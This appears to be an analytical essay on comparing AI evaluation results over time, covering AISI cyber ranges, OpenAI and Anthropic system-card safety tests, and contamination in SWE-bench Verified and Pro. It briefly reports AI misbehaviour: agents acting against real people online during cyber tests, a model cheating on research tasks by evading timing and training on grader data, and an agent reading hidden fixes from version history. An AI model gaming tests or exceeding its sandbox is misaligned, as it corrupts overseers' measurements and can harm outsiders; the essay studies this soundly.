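| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

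With ten attempts each, two equally able versions of Mythos Preview would differ by at least three successes, the gap between 3 and 6, in about a quarter of comparisons. The average number of steps completed would usually distinguish two versions better because it uses more information from each run.

Zero Energy took five months to build. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security staff were defending the network, so the result does not show that the public version of either model could break into a well-guarded company.

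The test conditions had also changed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. That is 29 times the narrow suite's cap, though the run cost only $168. AISI had also cut off internet access. Its earlier cyber tests had allowed it, but AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, agents had acted against real people and organisations online. The new series differs from the old one in its tasks, scoring and budget, and perhaps in internet access. Nobody can separate the effects of these differences using the published results.

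### All or nothing

A pass-or-fail result suits some questions, such as whether a model belongs in "Critical", OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk. A model belongs there if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. One way to test this is to give the model a hardened target and see whether it succeeds. AISI considers the Zero Energy results to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models.

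The same result is nearly useless for tracking a trend, because no link can start from a perfect score. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 74% to 100%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts, its true rate could be as high as 26%, so the gap between the two models would be at least 2 log-odds units, with no upper limit.

Tests that require a long chain of successes can also make steady progress look sudden. If an attack has 32 steps and the model must get every one right, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack in 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it will do so in 19%, and at 99% in 72%. Real attacks are more forgiving, because a model can often retry a step or go around it, but the effect is in the same direction.

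The leap on Zero Energy was probably not only an effect of scoring, because AISI observed both Astra models doing original security research, which it had not seen on its ranges before. Even so, other tests of the same models show much smaller differences. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and scored 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Those scores are too close to the maximum to measure the gap between the models, and the scores on Zero Energy are too far apart to measure it. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, whereas AISI reported success against a network it calls hardened, so the two organisations evidently use different thresholds for that term.

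Time and cost may be the best graded measures left. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost less than half as much. Evaluators can keep tracking these figures once every attempt succeeds, but only for models that finish. AISI would need to count intermediate steps, as it did on The Last Ones, to include models that don't finish.

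### One older model and a head start

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, is the only earlier model that AISI ran on Zero Energy. It failed, which shows that the range is not trivially easy and that OpenAI's models became able to solve it somewhere between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. This result does not connect Zero Energy to the earlier results. Sol came out after AISI's May post, and AISI did not run Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 on the new range, so the two sets of results have no model in common. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference.

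AISI acknowledged that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, warns more generally that a low score at a single tight budget may reflect the test's setup rather than the model's ability.

Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in some attempts but not all, so running it on Zero Energy would be the most useful next step. AISI would have to record how far it got, because a pass-or-fail score of zero would add little. Models with downloadable weights could provide a more lasting link between old and new ranges. AISI found in July that the best of them performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, models comparable to Astra will be available for download during 2027, and AISI could run them on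 every range for as long as it likes.

A setup error complicates all of these comparisons. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The models began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The earlier ranges also start after the attacker has gained access, so in this one respect the error made Zero Energy more like them.

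The error made the range easier, so the comparison with Sol depends on whether it affected all three models. If it did, Sol's failure is stronger evidence of limited ability, but if it affected only the Astra models, some of their advantage came from the setup. Mathur describes the error as affecting those two and does not mention it in connection with Sol.

AISI plans to correct the error and to test starting points outside and inside the network separately. Success rates on the corrected range will not be comparable with December's unless AISI runs at least one model on both versions. GPT-6.2 Astra is the obvious choice, but if it passes every attempt on both, the success rates will be identical no matter how much the head start helped. AISI would then have to compare how long the runs took and how many tokens they used.

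## Safety tests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's model reports

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major model. The card reports the model's results on safety tests and the company's conclusions about risk. Most cards compare the new model with a few earlier ones, so together they should form a series. Since 2025 both developers have retired tests that had become too easy. OpenAI replaced its main test of harmful answers with a harder one. Anthropic dropped a few tests at a time, kept some old ones for comparison, and came to rely more on expert judgment.

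### OpenAI's two sets of forbidden requests

OpenAI tests whether a model will produce content that its policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. Another model grades the answers, and the score is the share that do not break the policy. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI reported that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set, which therefore no longer showed small changes in safety. It planned to stop publishing those scores soon and to report results on a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, whose conversations resemble real ones and run over many turns.

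OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* report had already given results on both sets in July. Both sets therefore appeared in reports for at least two releases, and at least five models were tested on both: ChatGPT agent, o3, GPT-4o, and the fast and reasoning versions of GPT-5. By March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave results only on the Production Benchmarks.

Five models were tested on both the old standard set and the new one, but their scores on the standard set were too high for a useful overlap run. ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 in six of the standard set's eight categories, so those categories can't be used to link the two sets. It scored 0.996 and 0.988 in the other two, which both cover personal data, and 0.932 in the new set's single personal-data category. The new set is therefore harder by either 2.9 or 1.8 log-odds units, depending on which old category is used, and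 this link is too uncertain to be of much use.

The new, harder set revealed differences that the standard set had hidden. ChatGPT agent and o3 were level on the standard set, but on non-violent hate in the harder set, OpenAI reported 0.926 for ChatGPT agent and 0.840 for o3, so o3 failed more than twice as often.

### A replacement that kept changing

The Production Benchmarks have also changed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added test sets in October 2025, including one on users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which an artificial user reacts to what the model writes. These tests grade every answer the model gives in a conversation, while OpenAI's other tests grade only the final one.

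In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) merged the harassment category into hate and renamed the violence category "gore". The gore test itself did not change, but hate scores from before and after May cover different conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) later warned that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

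OpenAI partly makes up for this by running some earlier models again. The May card covers four Instant models, the fast versions that answer most everyday chats. Converted from its scores, these are the percentages of answers that broke OpenAI's policies:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 7.9% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 9.3% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
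| Extremism | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Hate | 7.7% | 14.8% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Self-harm | 16.4% | 6.4% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Gore | 15.6% | 23.4% | 13.3% | 29.7% |
| Sexual content | 6.8% | 6.0% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.6% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 19.0% |

The average failure rate across the eight categories rose from 9% for GPT-5.1 to 14% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5's results differed significantly only from those of the previous model, GPT-5.3, and found significant increases for gore and sexual content. Testing only against the previous model can miss a gradual increase over several releases. Failures on sexual content involving minors rose at every release, from 7.6% to 19%, but the last increase was not significant by itself and OpenAI did not test the total increase.

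Some categories also seem to be very small. GPT-5.3 passed every extremism case, so six failures by GPT-5.5 would have been a significant change at the usual 5% level. OpenAI did not mark the change as significant, which suggests that GPT-5.5 had fewer than six failures. If OpenAI scored each conversation once, the only size that fits all four extremism scores is 53 conversations, with one failure for GPT-5.2 and three for GPT-5.5. Three failures in 53 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 16%.

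A rise in failures could also come with a drop in needless refusals. In early 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported both how often a model complied with harmless requests and how often it avoided forbidden content. The May table gives only the second measure, so readers cannot tell whether newer models simply became less safe or traded some safety for refusing fewer harmless requests.

### Hard cases and regression to the mean

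OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A pilot in the March card gives a rough idea of the difference. OpenAI took conversations typical of recent use, had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last answer in each, and estimated that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with the harassment policy, which is about one failure in 2,100. GPT-5.5 Instant failed 17% of the hate cases in the Production Benchmarks, a rate hundreds of times higher, though the two models differ.

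Using hard cases reduces the testing needed to find failures. Finding 20 failures would take about 43,000 typical conversations at the pilot's failure rate, but fewer than 120 at the rate on the hard cases. The drawback is regression to the mean, which means that results chosen for being extreme tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 requests. It fails half the time on 1,000 difficult ones and 2% of the time on the other 9,000, which makes 680 failures. A developer turns those 680 requests into a test. The model's original score on the test is zero, because the test contains only requests it failed. If the unchanged model answers them again, it will fail only about 254 and score 63%.

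Running the old model again, as OpenAI does, removes this effect because both models then get a fresh attempt. But a test built from the old model's failures is still biased against that model, because it includes requests that only the old model fails. Suppose two equally safe models each always fail on a fixed 5% of requests, and half of those requests are the same for both. On this test, the old model would score zero and the new one 50%.

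Gains on such a set are therefore weaker evidence than losses. ChatGPT agent may have scored higher than o3 partly because OpenAI chose cases that o3 handled badly. In the GPT-5 card, the fast version of GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o in several categories, and the May table shows more losses. This selection cannot easily explain the losses, because OpenAI collected failures from existing models, which would if anything make a new model look better. OpenAI could measure the bias by adding the newest model's failures to the set and checking how much the gap between the two models changes.

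### Old names on updated models

When OpenAI includes older models in its cards for comparison, it uses figures from the latest versions of those models and notes that these may differ slightly from the figures published at launch. An analyst who combines launch figures from one card with comparison figures from another may therefore be mixing results from different versions of the same model.

Versions of a model released under the same name can differ substantially. The October addendum compared the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant with the 3 October update. OpenAI reported that its work on mental health had cut unsatisfactory answers in that area by 65% to 80%. When failures are rare, that is a gain of 1.0 to 1.6 log-odds units. If the old test were run before such an update and the new test after it, the conversion between the tests would include the model's improvement, making the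 new test look easier than it is.

The August card identifies versions by month, which makes this mistake easier to avoid. It also shows another break in the trend. Its baseline for disallowed content is the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, whereas the May card tested the version OpenAI released in May, so the two tables may have no identical model in common.

OpenAI handled a change to HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, much more carefully. In the May card, OpenAI introduced new software for the test and a penalty for long answers. It recomputed the scores of three older models and published the adjusted score, the unadjusted score, the average answer length and the formula. GPT-5.3 Instant's answers averaged 1,724 characters, 276 below the neutral length of 2,000. At 2.99 points per 500 characters, that adds 1.65 points and raises its score from 47.9 to the published 49.6. The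 August card repeats the May figures for two of the models, so readers can continue the series.

OpenAI has replaced or dropped other tests too. In March it replaced an old test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) with a harder one and ran GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking on the new version. It also announced it would drop two tests of whether a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking had done worse on both than GPT-5 Thinking, and a manual review suggested that much of the fall came from disagreements between the monitor and the answer grader. OpenAI published the low scores and the diagnosis before dropping the tests. But the series ends with a decline, and rescoring the stored answers with a repaired grader would show how much of that decline was real.

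### What Anthropic dropped and kept

Anthropic had used most of its hazard tests to rule out danger. If a model failed tasks that a dangerous model would have to pass, Anthropic could conclude that the model was below a threshold. If the model passed, the test could no longer rule out danger, but this did not show that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reported that many tests had reached this point. It described the automated tests for the higher biological threshold as largely saturated, along with most of the AI research tests and all of the hacking tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, had a different list of tests.

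| Test | Claude Opus 4.6, February | Claude Mythos Preview, April |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.79 and 0.90 | Kept: 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.483 | Kept: 0.574 |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | Did not fully succeed | Kept: did not fully succeed |
| Virology protocol trial, critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 | Kept: 4.3 |
| Creative biology questions | 0.603 | Dropped: replaced by expert questioning |
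| Short computational biology tasks | Passed the lower threshold on all six | Dropped: doubts about tasks and scoring |
| Six AI research tasks | Saturated or nearly so | Five kept for comparison |
| Second AI research suite | 0.612 | Kept: 0.65 |
| Cybench, public hacking exercises | 0.93 | Kept: 1.00 |
| CyberGym, reproducing known software flaws | 0.66 | Kept: 0.83 |
| Custom hacking exercises | Solved 45 of 49, including Cybench's | No separate results |

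Both cards also left out biology tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated. Anthropic had no internal chemical tests to retire. In February it relied on partners and monitoring, and in April two chemical weapons specialists put questions to Mythos Preview.

The April card added a trial in which biologists with access to the model tried to plan a catastrophe, and an RNA sequence design test that 57 people had also taken. It also added a test of whether models could exploit flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Anthropic ran the Firefox test on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well, so three models have results on both that test and CyberGym. The Firefox test includes 250 attempts, but nearly all of the successful ones relied on the same two flaws. It therefore provides much less independent information than 250 unrelated attempts would, a problem that PISA's clustered reading items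 also had.

The announcements did not always match what happened next. In February Anthropic wrote that it was discontinuing the six AI research tasks, but it listed all six again in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In June, Anthropic reported four hacking tests in depth for Claude Sonnet 5. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, which shows how far the hacking suite has moved from exercises to real software. Of these, only Firefox 147 was among the hacking tests in the April card, so it is the natural link between the two lists.

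### Too easy for a threshold, still useful for a trend

Anthropic often called a test saturated when models had passed its threshold, even if their scores were far below the maximum. Its February card listed CyberGym, with a score of 66%, among the saturated hacking tests. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the same test. CyberGym would not count as saturated under the definition used by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, which requires scores close to the maximum.

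The AI research tasks show the difference even more clearly. In one, a model speeds up the training of a small language model. Anthropic set the threshold at a fourfold speed-up, which it equated with four to eight hours of human work. Opus 4.5 reached 16.5-fold, Opus 4.6 34-fold and Mythos Preview 52-fold. The task had been useless for some time as evidence that a model was below the threshold, but its scores still ranked the three models.

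Anthropic dropped the creative biology questions while they were still informative. Scores had risen from 0.488 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.524 for Opus 4.5 and 0.603 for Opus 4.6. The series ended just before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as significantly more capable than any model before it. Anthropic said that expert questioning now served the test's purpose, and that the test had played only a small part in its decisions. This justifies giving the test less weight, but it is a weak reason not to publish another score.

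The rule for counting an exercise as solved can also make a test look finished too soon. In February Anthropic counted a hacking exercise as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt would pass about 96% of the time, so a model can score 100% on a suite while failing most attempts. The average success rate of single attempts, which Anthropic also reported for Cybench, leaves more room to measure improvement.

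Scores with no upper limit also have weaknesses. For one programming task, Anthropic reports the best speed-up from many attempts, which depends heavily on luck. Opus 4.5 reached a 252-fold speed-up and Opus 4.6 only 190-fold, although Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with different supporting software. Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat on the research tasks. In one case it moved work outside the timed part of the program, and in the other it trained on the grader's test data. Anthropic excluded those runs, but readers have to trust that it caught them all.

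### Rescored models and a stricter threshold

Comparing scores from before and after a grading correction can show false progress, as Cybench illustrates. The February card gave average success rates of 0.79 for Opus 4.5 and 0.93 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic then discovered that it had marked some correct answers as wrong. According to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the April card, the chart in that card gives 0.89 for Opus 4.5 and 1.00 for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Comparing Opus 4.6's original 0.93 with Mythos Preview's 1.00 would suggest an improvement, but the corrected scores show none. The selection of exercises also changed slightly, from 37 of the 40 in February to 35 in April.

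Anthropic warned that the Cybench numbers might not match earlier ones. It also disclosed a fault in the AI research tasks that had limited how much text some models could handle at once. It reran Opus 4.6 and published the new scores, which did not change its earlier conclusions.

Changing a test's threshold can reverse the verdict without affecting the scores. In the virology trial, biologists write instructions for recovering a virus with help from the model, and experts count the mistakes that would each ruin the procedure. Anthropic originally considered an average below 4.5 mistakes out of 18 an important signal. In February, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, arguing that this better reflected the obstacles to carrying out a protocol in a laboratory. In April, Mythos Preview's users averaged 4.3 mistakes, which is below the old threshold but well above the new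 one.

The stricter limit may well be better, and Anthropic adopted it before publishing the result for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also published the averages, so readers can apply either limit. However, the time allowed in the trial also changed. Participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with the next two models, which may explain part of the drop from 8.4 mistakes to 5.6 and part of the later rise to 6.6.

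### From thresholds to overall risk

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under earlier versions, the company had to decide whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular safety level, and its system cards presented tests as evidence for or against crossing a threshold. It still has to decide whether a model crosses the new policy's thresholds, but it now gives more weight to an overall judgment of the model's abilities, likely misuse and safeguards. Regular risk reports assess all of the company's models, and each system card explains how the new model changes that assessment.

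An overall judgment of risk is closer to what a decision-maker needs, since a dangerous ability behind strong safeguards may cause little harm. But it is a poor way to track a trend. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview as very low "but higher than for previous models", so the label stayed the same while the risk rose. It chose very low again for Claude Opus 5 in July, then moved to low for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. That change is therefore weak evidence of how much the models' abilities had grown.

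Conclusions are also increasingly comparisons with other models. In May Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and in July it described the AI research ability of Opus 5 as comparable to that of Mythos 5. Such comparisons are easy to understand but don't show how far apart the models are. If every model in a chain is "comparable" to the one before, the last could still be much stronger than the first. Anthropic recognised this danger in its biology tests, warning that gradual changes can hide the fact that a model has crossed an important threshold. Alongside the Mythos Preview judgment, it introduced a numerical index that combines many benchmarks.

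Judgments can be compared over time if the method stays constant, but Anthropic changed how it surveyed its staff. In February, 5 of 16 employees answered that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher or was likely to within three months, given better supporting tools. Anthropic then questioned those five further and reported that none still held this view. In April, 1 of 18 answered that Mythos Preview could already do so, and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months, but Anthropic did not follow up. The published results suggest a jump from none to five, although the initial answers hardly differ, at 5 of 16 and 5 of 18.

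### The dispute over uninformative scores

The developers have a reasonable case for dropping tests. They learn little about a new model from a near-perfect score, and faulty scoring can mislead everyone who reads the results. Anthropic's rule-out tests were no longer useful once models passed them, and publishing the results without explaining this could make a model look either dangerous or harmless. Anthropic also does not present judgment as an improvement on measurement. In the April card, it described reports from its own staff as inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable, but the model had scored too high on most of the objective tests for them to be informative.

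Outside readers cannot use an unreleased model or question the employees who have. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the decision to release that model was right but complained that the formal tests no longer revealed much and that Anthropic was relying on impressions. In a second post, thezvi doubted that the process would give the right answer for Opus 5. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, another critique of the card, objected that Anthropic's hacking tests were saturated while its policy still had no formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it was hard to show others the basis for its judgment on automated research.

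Outsiders could use old scores to check part of the argument, though the scores would not settle these disputes. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) provides a precedent. The policy did not require new tests for that model, but Anthropic ran automated ones anyway to track progress. Both developers still report the SecureBio virology questions, although their models long ago passed the experts' average of 22.1%. OpenAI describes its 350 questions as fully held out, so they could link the two companies' series if both used the same tools and settings.

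The usefulness of a retired test depends on what it measures. Once two models have scored 100% on Cybench, a third perfect score adds almost no information. But developers want scores on a test of harmful answers to stay at the ceiling, so a fall would be a warning. OpenAI uses its pilot on typical conversations mainly to look for such falls, and the old standard set could serve the same purpose. When GPT-5.5 Instant did worse on the hard cases in May 2026, a score on the standard set would have shown whether it also did worse on the easier requests that earlier models had refused almost every time.

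## SWE-bench Verified and the leaking of test items

OpenAI replaced its old test of harmful answers because models had almost stopped failing it. In February 2026 it dropped a much better-known test, SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the answers. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair real software. Developers also used it as a hazard evaluation, though it wasn't designed as one. OpenAI tracked and forecast progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic's 2025 system cards used a hard subset of the problems as evidence on whether models could work autonomously and do AI research.

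Each problem in SWE-bench comes from a bug report or feature request that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the request and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests for the fix succeed and nothing else has broken. The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. OpenAI then had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

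### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One test, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features that the model had no reason to add.

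The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had chosen because a strong model often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied the figure to the whole benchmark, which would mean about 297 faulty problems out of 500. OpenAI found 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362 problems in this round. The audit was unlikely to catch tests that accept wrong answers, because models rarely fail those problems.

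To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details they could only have learned in training. GPT-5.2 supplied the original fix to a problem after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recalled the text of a request and the changed line of code from the problem's ID number alone. This was hard to prevent because the fixes were on public websites before SWE-bench existed, so even the earliest scores in the series may be contaminated.

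OpenAI did not publish the share of problems each model remembered, so the effect on scores is uncertain, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required and the description left out, and correctly recalled which later version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and earlier models may have solved some of them too, but recall could account for a large part of the apparent progress.

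Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two errors do not simply cancel, because recall helps most on the faulty problems. A model that remembers the original fix knows the function name that a badly written test requires. As models remember more, they can score above the limit that the faults should impose. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, according to figures collected in *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. It must therefore have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have remembered the fixes, or guessed unusually well what the original programmers had done.

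### Why a leaked item is a bad anchor

The 1986 reading survey went wrong because its anchor items had drifted, even though they had not leaked. Leaks are a more dangerous cause of drift because they always make items easier.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 anchor items and 20 have leaked. A model that could solve half of the items without having seen them solves 40 of the 80 secret ones and all 20 leaked ones, so it scores 60% instead of 50%, or 0.41 instead of 0 in log-odds. Only ten of its 60 successes are false, since it would have solved half of the leaked items anyway, and a false success looks the same as a real one.

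The error then carries over into the link. Suppose the model scores 30% on the new suite, which is −0.85 in log-odds. The new suite is actually 0.85 units harder than the anchors, but the evaluator measures a difference of 1.25. If a later model scores 60% on the new suite, its correct score on the old scale is 78%, but the faulty link gives 84%. Every later score converted to the old scale is too high by the same 0.41 log-odds units, even if nothing on the new suite has leaked. If ability grows by one log-odds unit every six months, the error makes a forecast date about two and a half months too early.

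The size of the error depends on the share of leaked items, f, and the model's true success rate, p:

error in log-odds = ln( 1 + f / ( (1 − f) × p ) )

This assumes that the model solves every leaked item. If a fifth of the items leaked, the error is 0.81 for a model that would solve 20% without the leak and 0.27 for one that would solve 80%. A leak that reached all the overlap models therefore distorts both the slope and the position of the link. The distortion would be different if only the newer models were exposed.

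An evaluator who knows which items leaked, and has kept the result for each item, can drop the leaked ones and recalculate. The model's score on the other 80 is 50%, which is correct. Dropping the leaked items removes an error of 0.41 and raises the standard error only from 0.20 to 0.22. Finding out which items leaked is harder. Questioning a model, as OpenAI did, can prove that it remembers some items but can't rule out that it remembers others.

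### The move to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had published in September 2025. Other organisations continued to report scores on the old test. The research group Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* but still runs 484 of the 500 problems. Epoch AI also made a major upgrade to its supporting software in February 2026, so even its own scores from before and after the upgrade are not automatically comparable.

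The new test is much harder than Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 Verified problems need a change of only one or two lines, while the average solution in Pro changes 107 lines across four files. Models that scored over 70% on Verified scored about 23% on Pro when it was introduced, a drop of at least 2.05 in log-odds.

The two tests draw on different software projects and have no problems in common, so only models scored on both can link them. Morph lists eight such models, with nearly all the scores reported by the models' developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 80.6% on Verified and 54.2% on Pro, while Fable 5 scored 95.0% and 80.0%. Across the eight models, the drop from Verified to Pro averages 1.24 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

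The two estimates of this shift differ by at least 0.8 log-odds units, or about five months of progress at the rate above. The standard error of the average is only 0.06, which makes the link look far more certain than it is. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the test conditions. Scale's first runs stopped a model after 50 steps or $2 of spending, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6%. It scored 42.7% in later runs, which had a limit of 250 steps and no cap on cost, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The increase is 1.25 log-odds units, as large as the average difference between the two tests in the developers' figures.

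A plain shift may also be the wrong way to link the two tests. For the eight models, the slope of Pro scores against Verified scores is 0.73 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.88, so stronger models led by more on Verified than on Pro. Leaked answers could produce that pattern if the newest models had memorized the most, but so could faults in Pro that hold down strong models' scores. Overlap data cannot separate these explanations, because each score combines ability with the effect of whatever the model has seen.

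The choice of conditions also affects the trend on Pro itself. OpenAI later wrote that scores on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% matches Scale's capped run of GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 41.8% with the higher limits and its higher reasoning setting. Measured from 41.8%, the growth in log-odds is a third smaller.

### Faults in the replacement

Criticism of Pro began the day after OpenAI recommended it. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the required feature. In one problem, the original programmers had written a comparison backwards and later corrected it, but the benchmark copied the uncorrected tests, so a model had to reproduce the mistake to pass.

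OpenAI then audited the test and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents examined these in depth, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged problem separately and found 249 broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the public set, so OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% applies to the whole set, unlike the 59.4% for Verified. It could still be too low, because the reviewers did not examine problems that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

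A model that scored 80.3% failed only 144 problems, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. About 30 of the 200 are broken because their tests check too little, so the model must have passed others despite misleading instructions or over-strict tests. One possible explanation, as with Verified, is that it remembered the fixes.

Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, measured the grading errors directly. It ran ten model configurations three times on a random sample of 30 problems from each benchmark and had a language model judge the solutions. Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. If those rates held for every model, one that truly solved 20% of the problems would score 22% and one that solved 90% would score 69%, which would flatten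 the trend. Datacurve had an interest in the outcome, but its finding agrees with OpenAI's that over-strict tests are a serious problem.

Models could also find answers inside the test environment. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that some setups left the project's full version history on the machine, including the future fix. An agent with ordinary command-line tools could look up the fix or download the repaired code from the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked the relevant websites, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the answers. Morph cites a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited the history in 21 of 100 problems. A success obtained this way damages a link as much as contamination in the strict sense, where the answer was in the training data.

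In mid-June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis therefore replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index. The agent had not changed, but it had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests, so removing Pro raised its average. A plot of the index over time would show an 11-point jump in June.

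According to Morph, Scale released a second version of Pro's public set on 22 September, with 642 checked problems and no internet access for the agent. Scale kept the original set available under the label "v1", but a program that loads the dataset by name now gets the new version unless it specifies the old one. Two scores labelled "SWE-bench Pro" may therefore come from different sets of problems.

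### Reading a gap between public and private scores

SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 problems, was designed to limit leaks. Of these problems, 731 are public and come from software whose licences may discourage companies from training on it. Another 276 come from the private code of 18 start-ups, and Scale publishes only the scores on them. The remaining 858 come from 12 other open-source projects. Scale keeps these problems private so it can check whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones, and it does not publish the scores.

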